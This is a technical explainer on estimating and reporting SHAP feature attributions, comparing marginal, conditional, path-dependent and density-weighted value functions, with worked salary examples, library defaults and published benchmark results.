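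This is 72.5, the correct conditional value, with a bandwidth of 0.1, but it falls to 68.3 with a bandwidth of 1 and 56.9 with a bandwidth of 3. As the bandwidth $\sigma$ grows without limit, the result approaches the marginal value, 55. The same happens for any model and any coalition, because every weight approaches $e^0=1$ and the formula becomes the unweighted average that Kernel SHAP computes. An analyst who sets the bandwidth too wide therefore gets marginal values labelled as conditional ones.

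If the bandwidth is too narrow, the estimate depends on only a few rows. When the case being explained is one of the background rows and its values are unique, the method approaches exact matching, which gives every feature equal credit.

Aas and colleagues tried choosing the bandwidth with a corrected version of the Akaike information criterion, which balances fit against flexibility. In principle, this means repeating the calculation for every coalition and every case, which is slow, so they also tried one bandwidth for all coalitions of the same size, and a fixed value of 0.1. In their three-feature simulations with a linear model, the criterion worked better than the fixed value when the features were Gaussian, but worse when they were skewed.

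No bandwidth solves the problem of large coalitions, because hardly any row is close to the case on ten features at once. Aas and colleagues found that weighting worked very well with up to about three known features, and that the Gaussian and copula methods did better with more. They therefore used weighting for small coalitions and the Gaussian formulas for large ones. This combined estimator had an error of 0.199 in the hardest simulation, compared with 0.307 for weighting alone.

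### A masked autoencoder

Neural networks can learn dependence that isn't Gaussian. The first of two methods by Frye and colleagues uses a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder turns a row of data into a distribution over short codes $z$, and the decoder turns a code back into a row. They add a second encoder that receives only the known features, with −1 in place of each absent one, and train it to produce codes similar to those of the full encoder. To complete a partial row, the method draws a code from this masked encoder and decodes it:

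$$\hat p(x'\mid x_S)=\int p_\theta(x'\mid z)\,r_\psi(z\mid x_S)\,dz.$$

One autoencoder serves all coalitions, and an analyst can reuse it for every model fitted to the same data. The main assumption is that the features are independent given the code, which had between 2 and 16 numbers in these experiments. The decoder generates each feature separately from the code, so any dependence between features that the code fails to capture is lost.

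The completed row may also contradict the known features. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that such an autoencoder, trained on small photographs, changed parts of the picture it had received as known, such as the colour of a truck's cab and a dog's right ear. The analyst can restore the known pixels before running the model, but the generated part still comes from a slightly different picture.

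### A surrogate trained on masked inputs

The second method of Frye and colleagues takes the regression route. They train a new network $g$, the surrogate, to predict the original model's output from a masked input, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_S\bigl[(f(x)-g(x_S))^2\bigr],$$

where $S$ is a random coalition drawn with the Shapley weights. After training, $g(x_S)$ is the estimate of $v(S)$. This requires no artificial inputs to $f$ and about a tenth as many model evaluations as the autoencoder for the same precision. The disadvantages are that every model needs its own surrogate, and that a single network has to learn the answers for all coalitions.

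Yeh and colleagues prove that a surrogate that fully minimises this error on a finite dataset gives the same estimates as exact matching. For any one coalition, the surrogate receives the same input for all rows that share the same known values, so it must give them the same output. The output that minimises squared error over those rows is the mean of their predictions, which is what matching computes. If every value in the data is unique, each row matches only itself for every coalition but the empty one. The best surrogate then outputs $f(x)$ for all of those coalitions, and all features get equal credit.

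In practice, networks usually don't reach this minimum. Frye and colleagues chose their surrogate's settings using held-out data, and Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that strong regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, can prevent the collapse. The theorem also doesn't cover how a surrogate behaves on cases outside its training data. But it does imply that a bigger network and longer training on the same rows won't eventually produce the true conditional expectation.

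The risk of a wrong estimate is greatest for unusual cases. Yeh and colleagues consider the model $10x_1-10x_2$ with three independent standard normal features, the third of which the model ignores. For the case (3, −3, 10), the prediction is 60 and the correct attributions are 30, 30 and 0. If no other row has a third value near 10, a flexible surrogate can output 60 whenever that feature is known, because the only such case in its training data had a prediction of 60. Even if the surrogate's estimates for all the other coalitions are correct, the attributions become 15, 15 and 30, so the irrelevant feature gets half of the total.

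In their experiment, a nearest-neighbour surrogate trained on 100,000 rows still gave the third feature more credit than the average of the other two. Drawing samples from a smoothed version of the data brought the third feature's credit close to zero with somewhat more than 10,000 rows.

Zhao and colleagues found the same problem in real data on bicycle rentals and incomes. They added a column of pure noise that was usually near 0 but near 10 in one row out of a thousand (about 15 rows of the rental data and 33 of the income data). Surrogates trained on the full training sets gave this column high importance for cases where it was near 10.

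### What the error score measures

The true value function is unknown for real data, so Frye and colleagues score an estimate by its mean squared distance from the model's full prediction, averaged over test cases, coalitions and classes. Lower is better:

| Data | Splicing | Autoencoder | Surrogate | Exact matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | – |
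| census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | – |
| handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | – |

The surrogate had the lowest score of the three general methods on all four datasets, as expected, because its training minimises that score. It was also the more stable of the two networks over ten training runs on the abalone data, where its score had a standard deviation of 0.0001, compared with 0.0009 for the autoencoder.

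Even a perfect estimate would not score zero, because the known features rarely determine the prediction. In the salary example, knowing only that someone has a degree leaves both 43 and 85 possible, so the best guess, 64, is always off by 21. In general, the expected score for a coalition has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-\hat v(S))^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(f(X)\mid X_S)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[(v(S)-\hat v(S))^2\bigr].$$

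The first part is the variation in the predictions that remains once $S$ is known, which no estimator can reduce. The second part is the estimator's own error. For the drug data, exact matching gives 0.0436 for the first part, which leaves errors of 0.0005 for the surrogate, 0.0100 for the autoencoder and 0.0198 for splicing.

For abalone the floor is unknown. From the scores, we know the surrogate's own error is 0.0093 smaller than the autoencoder's, but the remaining 0.0200 could be nearly all floor or include a sizeable error. Scores can therefore rank estimators for one model and dataset, but a low score alone doesn't mean the estimate is good.

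A low score also doesn't guarantee that the attributions for a particular case are accurate. If an estimated probability is off by 0.3 for one case in a thousand, the score rises by only 0.00009, which is less than the surrogate's variation from one training run to the next. Attributions also depend on differences between coalitions' values. Errors of equal size in two coalitions cancel if they are in the same direction and add up if they are in opposite directions, but the score is the same in both cases.

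The choice of test cases also matters. When every feature value is unique, exact matching tested on its own training rows has zero error for every coalition except the empty one, yet it gives every feature equal credit. Testing on held-out cases reveals this failure. Deliberate manipulation may be harder to detect, since Yeh and colleagues found that the surrogate's error can stay low even after someone has altered its training objective.

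### Too few rows or the wrong assumptions

Zhao and colleagues divide the error in an attribution into two parts. Let $\hat v_N$ be the estimate from $N$ rows and $\hat v_\infty$ the estimate that the same method would reach with unlimited data. Then

$$\phi(\hat v_N)-\phi(v)=\bigl[\phi(\hat v_N)-\phi(\hat v_\infty)\bigr]+\bigl[\phi(\hat v_\infty)-\phi(v)\bigr].$$

They call the first bracket observation bias, although it includes random error, and the second structural bias. Observation bias comes from having too few rows, and structural bias comes from wrong assumptions. Exact matching has only observation bias. A fixed baseline needs no data and has only structural bias. The Gaussian method in the $X_2=X_1^2$ example also has only structural bias once there are enough rows to estimate the covariance. Widening a bandwidth or shrinking a network usually reduces observation bias but increases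 structural bias.

To see how much data different methods need, Zhao and colleagues compared attributions from small samples with those from the full training set. Marginal attributions stabilized at about 1,000 rows. For the income data, the surrogate's attributions still differed clearly from the full-data results at 10,000 of the 32,561 rows. This is a practical reason to use marginal values when data are scarce, but only for an analyst who accepts their structural bias or wanted marginal values anyway.

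Zhao and colleagues also looked for structural bias by adding a column for minutes worked per week to data that already had one for hours. The two columns carry identical information, so their conditional attributions should be equal. The surrogate gave credit to both, but in different amounts. The researchers interpret this gap as structural bias, but imperfect learning from a finite sample could also cause it. Either way, analysts can run this simple test on any conditional estimator by duplicating a column.

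### Confidence intervals

Most software reports conditional attributions without any margin of error. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, provides confidence intervals for a feature's importance across a whole dataset. The worth of a coalition is

$$V(S)=-\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-v(S))^2\bigr],$$

which is the floor from the previous formula with a minus sign. A feature's Shapley value in this game is the amount of variance in the predictions that knowing the feature removes, averaged over the joining orders.

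The method fits a Gaussian copula to part of the data and uses it to compute a contribution for each remaining row, then rotates the parts until every row has a contribution. The importance is the mean of these contributions, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$. Because $\hat v(S)$ is an average of a few random draws, squaring its difference from $f(x)$ inflates the result. To remove this inflation, Gnasso splits the draws into two independent halves, computes the difference from $f(x)$ for each half's average, and multiplies the two differences.

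With 500 rows and five independent Gaussian features, between 91% and 96% of the 95% intervals contained the true importance. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage for those two fell to 73% and 68%, and larger samples did not improve it. Gnasso recommends reporting a single importance for a group of features this closely related, or estimating the standard error with a bootstrap.

Coverage also fell, to 80% and 88%, when the method assumed a Gaussian copula but the dependence between two features was strongest at low values. The intervals account for sampling error, but not for the shift in their centre that a wrong copula causes. Gnasso proves that this shift is at most a constant times the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true copula and the best approximation of the assumed type. A nearly correct copula therefore shifts the intervals only slightly,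 but an analyst can't calculate the bound without knowing the true copula.

These intervals don't apply to single predictions. Intervals for those would require estimating the data's density around one case, which is much harder. The intervals also don't show whether the model uses a feature. For the model $2x_1+x_3$, the intervals for an unused feature whose correlation with $x_1$ was 0.8 excluded zero in all 60 simulated datasets.

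### Which estimator does best

Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) made the broadest comparison, in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*. They simulated eight Gaussian features with different levels of correlation, fitted models to 1,000 rows and explained 250 predictions. Because they knew the true distribution, they could measure the error in the attributions directly.

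The Gaussian and copula methods were generally the most accurate when the features were correlated, which is unsurprising for Gaussian data. The main exception was a purely linear model, where fitting a separate linear regression for each coalition was most accurate because the conditional expectation is linear in the known features. Once the model included the product $x_1x_2$, the linear regressions did badly. With standard normal features and a correlation of $r$, the expected value of that product given $x_1$ is $rx_1^2$, which a straight line can't fit. Projection pursuit regression, which adds up smooth curves in weighted combinations of the features, did much better.

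When the features were uncorrelated, Kernel SHAP's independence assumption was correct and its errors were among the smallest. Kernel SHAP also improved relative to the other methods when only 100 training rows were available, because that was too little data to estimate the dependence between features well.

Surrogate networks did less well here than in the experiments of Frye and colleagues, who had compared theirs only with splicing, an autoencoder and, for one dataset, exact matching. Separate regressions were usually more accurate, and they were also faster to train. In one test, the original surrogate network took almost 14 hours of processor time, while the projection pursuit regressions took less than two minutes.

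Speed after training matters more to anyone who has to explain many predictions. The sampling methods run the model for every combination of draw, coalition and case, which came to almost 16 million evaluations for 250 predictions. In the same test, the Gaussian method took 37 minutes to explain these predictions, while the projection pursuit regressions, once trained, took half a second.

Fitting a separate regression for each coalition becomes impractical when there are thousands of coalitions and each regression model is slow to train. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) avoids the repeated training by using TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a table of examples as part of its input and predicts new rows without further training. For each coalition, Olsen and Christensen give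 TabPFN the known columns and the predictions of the model being explained.

They scored the methods on real data with a version of the measure of Frye and colleagues that weights all coalitions equally. In the earlier simulations, this score had been strongly correlated with the error in the attributions. Some of the results, with the best TabPFN version for each dataset, are:

| Estimator | Abalone | Diabetes | Wine | Census income |
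|---|---|---|---|---|
| independence | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| masked autoencoder | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| separate random forests | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| separate TabPFN | 1.135 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

TabPFN scored best on diabetes, abalone, and a second version of the abalone data that included a categorical feature, where the models being explained were smooth. For wine and census income, the models were tree ensembles, whose predictions change in steps, and tree-based regressions did better. Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only slightly worse in these cases. That is fair for census income, where TabPFN took about three days on a graphics processor and the best method took 35 days on ordinary processors. It seems too generous for wine, because TabPFN improved on assuming independence by only about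 a fifth as much as the random forests did.

Both studies support the advice of Olsen and colleagues to use a Gaussian or similar method if the data nearly fit its assumptions, and otherwise an autoencoder or a regression of the same type as the model being explained. For a smooth model with a moderate number of features, TabPFN is now a strong choice for the regression. Olsen and Christensen also tried giving TabPFN the complete example table and marking features as missing only in the rows to be predicted. This worked poorly, probably because the network's training had included few tables with whole columns missing. One version scored 5.07 on the abalone data. When the example table had the same kind of gaps, the score improved to about 1.19, close to the 1.135 from separate tables.

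## What do common SHAP tools assume, and what should a report of SHAP values state?

SHAP software uses a particular value function even when an analyst leaves its settings unchanged. In the Python library SHAP, it is usually the marginal one, as Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. The R package shapr instead estimates conditional values with methods like those in the previous section. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *shapiq*, present a Python package that also assigns credit to groups of features, such as latitude and longitude, which identify an exact location only when both are known.

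| Tool | Value function | Where absent values come from |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, Kernel and linear explainers | marginal | background data |
| SHAP, tree explainer with background data | marginal | background data |
| SHAP, tree explainer without background data | path-dependent | training counts stored in the trees |
| shapr | conditional | a distribution estimated from training data |
| shapiq, tabular explainer | marginal or conditional | background data, or a distribution estimated from them |
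| shapiq, tree explainer | path-dependent by default | training counts stored in the trees |

Tree models have an additional value function, called "path-dependent", that other models lack. Supplying background data to the SHAP tree explainer is enough to switch it from path-dependent to marginal values, which the library calls "interventional". In shapiq the mode is a separate setting, and the interventional example in its source code both sets the mode and passes 100 reference rows. An analyst who switches libraries can therefore get different attributions for the same model.

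In version 0.47, the SHAP library changed the default setting of its tree explainer from "interventional" to "auto". This affected the setting's name more than the computed values. According to older documentation, the tree explainer already used path-dependent values when it had no background data, and *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) describes the interventional algorithm as the default whenever a user supplies a reference dataset. An older paper that reports "the default, interventional setting" may therefore contain path-dependent values if it used no background data.

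### Tree SHAP's two modes

A decision tree tests one feature at each split and sends the case left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds a prediction. In interventional mode, Tree SHAP uses the tree's structure to compute marginal values without going through the coalitions one by one. These values are exact for the given background rows, and the running time grows in proportion to the number of rows.

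Path-dependent mode needs only the tree and the number of training cases that went down each branch. To compute $v(S)$, the algorithm starts at the top of the tree. If a split tests a feature in $S$, the algorithm follows the branch that the case takes. Otherwise, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each by its number of training cases.

Suppose a second company has 100 employees, and experience and education are correlated there. Of the 50 with long experience, 40 have a degree. Of the 50 with short experience, only 10 do. A tree splits first on experience and predicts a salary of 40 (in thousands of dollars) for everyone with short experience. It splits the others on the degree and predicts 60 without one and 90 with one. For an employee with long experience and a degree, the three value functions are:

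| Known features | Path-dependent | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| experience | 84 | 75 | 84 |
| degree | 65 | 65 | 80 |
| both | 90 | 90 | 90 |

When only experience is known, the algorithm goes to the second split, where 40 of the 50 training cases had a degree, and returns $0.8\times90+0.2\times60=84$. This is the conditional value, because the counts at the second split include only people with long experience. When only the degree is known, the algorithm averages at the first split, where the counts are 50 and 50, and returns $0.5\times40+0.5\times90=65$. This is the marginal value. The conditional value is 80, because 40 of the 50 graduates have long experience, but the counts at the first split include all employees.

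In this tree, then, a known feature helps to predict an absent one only if the tree tests the known feature first. The attributions are:

| Value function | Experience | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| path-dependent | 23.5 | 4.5 |
| marginal | 19 | 9 |
| conditional | 16 | 12 |

The path-dependent attributions do not lie between the other two. They credit experience for the information it carries about the degree, as the conditional value function does, but do not credit the degree for its information about experience.

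Path-dependent attributions also depend on how the tree is arranged. If we rewrite this tree to split on the degree first and then, on both sides, on experience, its output stays the same for every input. The marginal and conditional attributions also stay the same, but the path-dependent ones become 11.5 for experience and 16.5 for the degree, which reverses their order. This violates a property that Sarpong and Commey list as implementation invariance, which requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. This is a serious objection because someone who knows the model's output for every input still can't predict which attributions the software will give.

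### Tests of the path-dependent mode

The developers of Tree SHAP originally presented the path-dependent calculation as the conditional expectation. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample with six rows of two binary features, following up on a problem users had pointed out online. The correct calculation weights two leaves by 2/3 and 1/3, but the algorithm weights each by 1/2.

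The error also matters in larger models. In the hardest simulation by Aas and colleagues, Tree SHAP was about as far from the conditional values as Kernel SHAP. With three features, it was slightly more accurate than Kernel SHAP when the features were Gaussian or skewed, and less accurate when their distribution had two peaks. With ten Gaussian features, it was slightly better at low and medium correlations and worse at high ones. This surprised Aas and colleagues because Tree SHAP was supposed to handle dependence better. The two-split tree shows how Tree SHAP can be less accurate, since its path-dependent attributions each differ from the conditional ones by 7.5, while the marginal ones differ by only 3.

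Frye and colleagues found that, on their random forest for predicting LSD use, Tree SHAP's attributions roughly followed the marginal ones but were larger for the most predictive feature and somewhat smaller for the others. They explain that trees tend to split on the most predictive features first, and that Tree SHAP is biased towards features used in early splits. Averaging over many trees doesn't remove this bias if most of them start with the same few features.

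### What the background data do

For marginal values, the background data determine what the prediction is compared with. In the original salary example, with all four kinds of employee as background, the graduate's attributions were 19.25 for experience and 10.75 for the degree. If the analyst uses only the 55-year-olds, the average prediction rises from 55 to 72.5. Experience then gets 0, because everyone in the background has the same experience as the graduate, and the degree gets 12.5. Both explanations are correct, but the first compares the graduate with the whole company and the second with people of the same age.

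The number of rows matters too. The SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random rows for the tree explainer. In the salary data, the predictions have a standard deviation of 20, so their average has a standard error of 2 over 100 random rows and 0.6 over 1,000. An error of 2 is noticeable when the total to divide is 30. The rows also have to be a random sample. Taking the first 100 rows of a table, as the shapiq example does, is risky if the table is sorted by date or income.

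SHAP sometimes uses only a sample of the background rows an analyst supplies. According to its *Release notes* (2026), version 0.52.0, from May 2026, added a log message that appears when this happens.

Path-dependent mode uses the counts of training examples stored in the trees as its background, so the analyst can't choose another comparison group. If a lender included extra defaulters in the training data to help the model learn from them, the counts reflect that mixture rather than the lender's real customers.

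### What independence buys in computation

Ignoring dependence makes exact calculation much easier. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that if all features are independent, a fast algorithm for computing the model's average output gives a fast algorithm for computing Shapley values, and vice versa.

The proof replaces a huge number of coalitions with a few averages. Take binary features and hold the feature of interest fixed at one of its values. Call the resulting model $g$, with $n$ remaining features, and let $V_k$ be the sum of $v(S)$ over all coalitions of $k$ of them. Now imagine that each remaining feature is known with probability $z/(1+z)$, and otherwise takes a random value from its own distribution. A particular coalition of size $k$ then has probability $z^k/(1+z)^n$, so the average output $\mathbb{E}_z[g]$ satisfies

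$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} z^k V_k=(1+z)^n\,\mathbb{E}_z[g].$$

Computing the average for $n+1$ values of $z$ gives $n+1$ linear equations, which determine all the $V_k$. Doing this for both values of the fixed feature gives its Shapley value. With twenty features, this takes 40 averages instead of about a million coalition values. The method assumes that the features are independent, so learning some of them doesn't change the distribution of the others.

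This helps only if the averages are easy to compute. They are for linear regressions, decision trees and sums of trees. For a tree, the chance of reaching each leaf is a product of simple probabilities. But for the probabilities from a logistic regression or a neural network with sigmoid units, computing the averages is #P-hard, even with independent features. It is at least as hard as problems such as counting the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with the same sum. For logistic regression, explaining the log odds instead avoids this difficulty, because the closed form for linear models then applies.

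Once features depend on one another, exact conditional values are hard to compute even for trivial models. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider a model that outputs one of its features, where the other features all depend on that one and are independent of each other given its value. Deciding whether that feature's attribution exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard. Computing exact conditional values is also #P-hard when the distribution is a table of data. Each conditional expectation takes one pass through the rows, but there are too many coalitions to evaluate them all. No one can therefore repair the path-dependent algorithm so that it gives exact conditional values quickly, unless these hard problems have fast solutions.

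Marginal values can be fast to compute even when the features are not fully independent. Marzouk and colleagues prove that for linear models, single trees and regression tree ensembles, computing them from a table of background data takes polynomial time, while computing conditional values is NP-hard. Marginal values are easier to compute because they ignore the dependence between known and absent features. But for tree ensembles that classify by majority vote, even baseline values are hard to compute.

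These results apply to exact computation in the worst case. Ten features form only 1,024 coalitions, and a computer can go through all of them. For larger problems an approximation may be good enough, so computational difficulty alone is a weak reason to report marginal values when conditional ones are needed to answer the question.

### What a reader needs to know

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting feature attributions. It covers the model and output, the definition of the features, the reference data, the value function, the sampling strategy, the axioms satisfied, the approximation error, sanity checks, measures of faithfulness or stability, and known failure modes. For SHAP values, the most important items are the value function, the background data, the output scale, the dependence between features and the estimator, because a reader can't interpret the values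 without them.

A report should give the value function as a formula or an unambiguous name, because even specialists mix up the labels. Sarpong and Commey write that the method of Frye and colleagues computes the interventional quantity over realistic completions, but it uses the conditional value function. The survey also calls path-dependent Tree SHAP an empirical conditional expectation and advises analysts to discuss "conditional TreeSHAP" when features have a structural relationship, although neither mode of Tree SHAP computes the conditional value function.

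A report should give the source of the background data, the number of rows and how the analyst selected them. Sarpong and Commey illustrate their checklist with a credit-risk model that uses Tree SHAP and 1,000 reference rows, and they list the result as exact, with no sampling error. It is exact for those 1,000 rows, but another 1,000 rows would give slightly different attributions.

The output scale is easy to overlook because it varies with the model. By default, the SHAP tree explainer gives attributions in log odds for XGBoost and LightGBM classifiers, but in probabilities for scikit-learn's random forests. An attribution of 0.5 in log odds raises a probability from 50% to 62%, or from 4.7% to 7.6%, depending on the starting probability. Probabilities are easier to read, but Aas and colleagues point out that the sum of some of the attributions can fall below 0 or above 1. They regard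 the choice of scale as more practical than mathematical. In the SHAP library, the choice also affects the value function, because the tree explainer offers the probability scale only in interventional mode.

A report should also list which features depend strongly on others, including any calculated from another column. Correlation coefficients can miss these dependencies. In the credit-risk example, income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that interventional values give the pair too little total credit, but that doesn't follow from the correlation. In a linear model where the two features are related only to each other, interventional and conditional values give the pair the same total and differ only in how they split it.

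The description of the estimator should include the software version and any settings that affect the result. For Kernel SHAP, these are the number of sampled coalitions and the random seed. For conditional values, the setting is the method used to estimate the distribution. The SHAP tree explainer has a fast approximate option that considers only one order of the features. In the two-split tree, it would follow the employee from the average of 62 to 84 and then to 90, giving 22 to experience and 6 to the degree. These are not Shapley values. The library's check that attributions add up to the prediction cannot distinguish the methods, because every set of attributions for that tree adds up to 28.

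A short but complete statement for the credit-risk model might read: "We computed marginal Shapley values for the log odds of default with Tree SHAP (version 0.52.0, interventional mode), using 1,000 randomly chosen training cases as the background data. Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71."

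## Can a value function respect both the model and the data?

The marginal value function depends on the model's outputs for inputs that may never occur, and the conditional one can credit features that the model doesn't use. Several researchers have tried to design a value function with neither fault.

No method can remove both faults completely. In the earlier example, the two binary features are always equal, so the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree on every input that occurs. A value function that uses only the outputs for those inputs must therefore give both models the same attributions. The dummy property requires zero for the second feature under $x_1$ and zero for the first under $x_2$. Both features would then get zero under both models, but efficiency requires the attributions for the input (1,1) to add up to 1/2. So every method must let impossible inputs affect the result, credit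 unused features, or give attributions that don't add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

The conflict is less severe when features are strongly related but every combination sometimes occurs, which leaves some room for compromise.

### Joint Baseline Shapley

Yeh and colleagues start from the baseline value function and multiply the model's output by the density $p$ of the data at the same spliced input:

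$$v(S)=f(x_S,b_{\bar S})\,p(x_S,b_{\bar S}).$$

An input that never occurs has zero density, so it contributes nothing, whatever the model outputs there. In the salary example, $p$ is the share of employees of each kind, and only four of the eight coalitions produce an employee who exists. With the 25-year-old without a degree as the reference, $v$ is 32/4 = 8 when nothing is known, 10.75 when only the degree is known, 15 when only age and experience are known, 21.25 when everything is known, and zero for the other four coalitions. The graduate's Shapley values are 5.125 for age, 5.125 for experience and 3 for the degree.

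These numbers are salaries multiplied by probabilities. The graduate and the reference each have probability 1/4, so dividing by 1/4 makes the numbers comparable with the ordinary baseline values. Age then gets 20.5, experience 20.5 and the degree 12, instead of 0, 35 and 18. Age gets credit because changing it alone turns a real employee into an impossible one.

In return, the method comes with a formal guarantee. Yeh and colleagues call a value function strongly $T$-robust if, for any density $p$ and any two models $f_1$ and $f_2$,

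$$\max_x |f_1(x)-f_2(x)|\,p(x)\le\varepsilon \quad\text{implies}\quad |v_{f_1}(S)-v_{f_2}(S)|\le T\varepsilon \ \text{ for every } S.$$

The condition lets the two models differ more where data are rarer. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, their outputs can differ by 1 where the density is 0.01 and by 100 where it is 0.0001. Joint Baseline Shapley meets the definition with $T=1$, because each $v(S)$ is the model's output at a single input multiplied by the density there.

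The marginal and baseline value functions fail this test, as one would expect, but so does the exact conditional one. Yeh and colleagues show this with the model $x_1$ and two independent standard normal features. Suppose someone adds 10 to the output whenever $x_2$ is between 4.9 and 5.1, which happens in about three cases in ten million. The largest difference between the models, weighted by density, is only about 0.00001. Yet for the case (0,5), the conditional value for known $x_2$ rises from 0 to 10. (Yeh and colleagues change the model only where $x_2$ has one exact value, which has probability zero, but a narrow band makes the same point.)

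This is a weak objection to conditional values, because the model's prediction for the case (0,5) has also risen from 0 to 10, so its explanation should change too. Any value function with $v=f(x)$ for the full coalition fails the definition of strong $T$-robustness, since $f(x)$ itself can change by $\varepsilon/p(x)$ and no single $T$ bounds that change for arbitrarily rare cases. A method can therefore be strongly $T$-robust for every case only if it does not explain the prediction.

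### The axioms behind the product

Yeh and colleagues also prove that their value function is the only one that satisfies seven axioms. Apart from robustness and symmetry, these are:

- **Linearity:** $v$ is linear in the model and in the density.
- **Dummy:** a feature that affects neither $f$ nor $p$ never changes $v$.
- **Null:** $v$ of the empty coalition depends only on $f$ and $p$ at the baseline.
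- **Set relevance:** $v(S)$ depends only on inputs that share the known values $x_S$.
- **Efficiency:** the attributions add up to $f(x)p(x)-f(b)p(b)$.

The proof first uses set relevance to replace $f$ and $p$ with versions that hold the features in $S$ fixed at $x_S$. These versions ignore the features in $S$, so $v(S)$ equals $v$ of the empty coalition by the dummy axiom. By the null axiom, this value depends only on the two numbers $f(x_S,b_{\bar S})$ and $p(x_S,b_{\bar S})$. By linearity in both, $v(S)$ is a constant times their product, and efficiency sets the constant to 1.

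The theorem is only as convincing as two of its axioms, linearity in the density and this version of efficiency. Linearity requires $v$ to double when $p$ doubles, although a doubled density is no longer a density. If linearity applies only to mixtures of distributions, the ordinary baseline value function also satisfies it, and only the robustness and efficiency axioms rule that function out. The efficiency axiom already assumes that the quantity to divide among the features is $f\cdot p$.

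Taufiq and colleagues object to exactly this, because an explanation of $f\cdot p$ can be badly wrong about $f$. Their example has two independent standard normal features and the model $f(x)=\exp(x_1^2/2)$. The product is

$$f(x)\,p(x)=e^{x_1^2/2}\cdot\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(x_1^2+x_2^2)/2}=\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-x_2^2/2},$$

which depends only on $x_2$. The feature that the model uses gets zero, and the feature that it ignores gets all the credit. For the case (2,1) and a baseline of (0,0), the ordinary baseline values are 6.39 and 0, while the joint ones are 0 and −0.063. The features are independent, so there was no problem with spliced inputs to solve in the first place.

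Taufiq and colleagues use a version of the method that averages over many baselines, and compare it with marginal values. That comparison is flawed because the average of $\exp(X_1^2/2)$ is infinite, so the marginal values don't exist. The calculation with a fixed baseline avoids this problem and supports the same objection. A simpler example is a model that outputs 1 for everyone. Its joint attributions add up to $p(x)-p(b)$, so they can all be zero only if the case and the baseline are equally common.

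Yeh and colleagues interpret the product $f(x)p(x)$ as the joint density of an outcome $y$ and the input, provided that $f(x)$ is the true probability of $y$. The attributions then describe what makes this combination likely, which is meaningful but not what attributions usually describe.

Their image experiment illustrates the difference. They explained a network trained on 50 classes of photographs, then deleted the pixels with the highest attributions and recorded how quickly two quantities fell. A smaller area under the curve means a faster fall:

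| Method | Area for $f\cdot p$ | Area for $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Baseline Shapley | 0.207 | 0.549 |
| baseline | 0.270 | 0.504 |
| conditional, from a surrogate | 0.348 | 0.556 |

The joint values were best at finding pixels that affect $f\cdot p$, but the ordinary baseline values were better at finding pixels that affect the model's output.

The method's practical advantage is that it needs only a density at particular inputs, which a classifier can estimate. Yeh and colleagues train the classifier to tell real rows from rows with some features set to the baseline. If $c(x)$ is its estimated probability that a row is real, the density is proportional to $c(x)/(1-c(x))$. For the photographs, training the classifier took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 for the surrogate network. Computing the attributions took about half an hour per image with either method.

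One robustness test used census data and a network that predicted high incomes partly from sex. A second network was trained to agree with it on over 99% of test cases but to respond to sex in the opposite direction where the estimated density was low. The baseline and marginal importance of sex turned negative, while its joint importance fell only slightly. The test favoured the joint values because the same density estimate determined both where the network changed and how much weight the joint values gave to those inputs. The sampled conditional importance of sex fell by more than half, but it also relied on an estimated density, so this result doesn't show how exact conditional values would respond.

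### ManifoldShap

Taufiq and colleagues propose a method that explains $f$ itself but averages its outputs only over a region $Z$ where the analyst trusts the model:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\,X\in Z]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[f(X)\,\mathbf 1(X\in Z)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]}{P(X\in Z\mid do(X_S=x_S))}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1(X\in Z)$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it. The definition works with a causal graph of the real-world features or with the marginal value function. In the marginal version, the analyst splices the known values into $K$ background rows as usual and weights each result by a classifier $g$, which estimates whether the input lies in $Z$:

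$$v(S)\approx\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S,x^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)\,g\bigl(x_S,x^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} g\bigl(x_S,x^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)}.$$

In the salary data, let $Z$ contain the four kinds of employee who exist. If only age is known, two of the four spliced inputs are 55-year-olds with 2 years of experience, and $Z$ excludes them. The other two have predictions of 60 and 85, so $v$ is 72.5, the same as the conditional value. The two value functions also agree for every other coalition, so age again gets 9.33. In the company with 100 employees, every combination of experience and degree occurs, so $Z$ excludes nothing and ManifoldShap gives the marginal values of 19 and 9.

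ManifoldShap lies between the two usual value functions, and the region determines which one it resembles more. ManifoldShap weights the allowed completions by how common they are in the whole dataset, not just among people with the known values.

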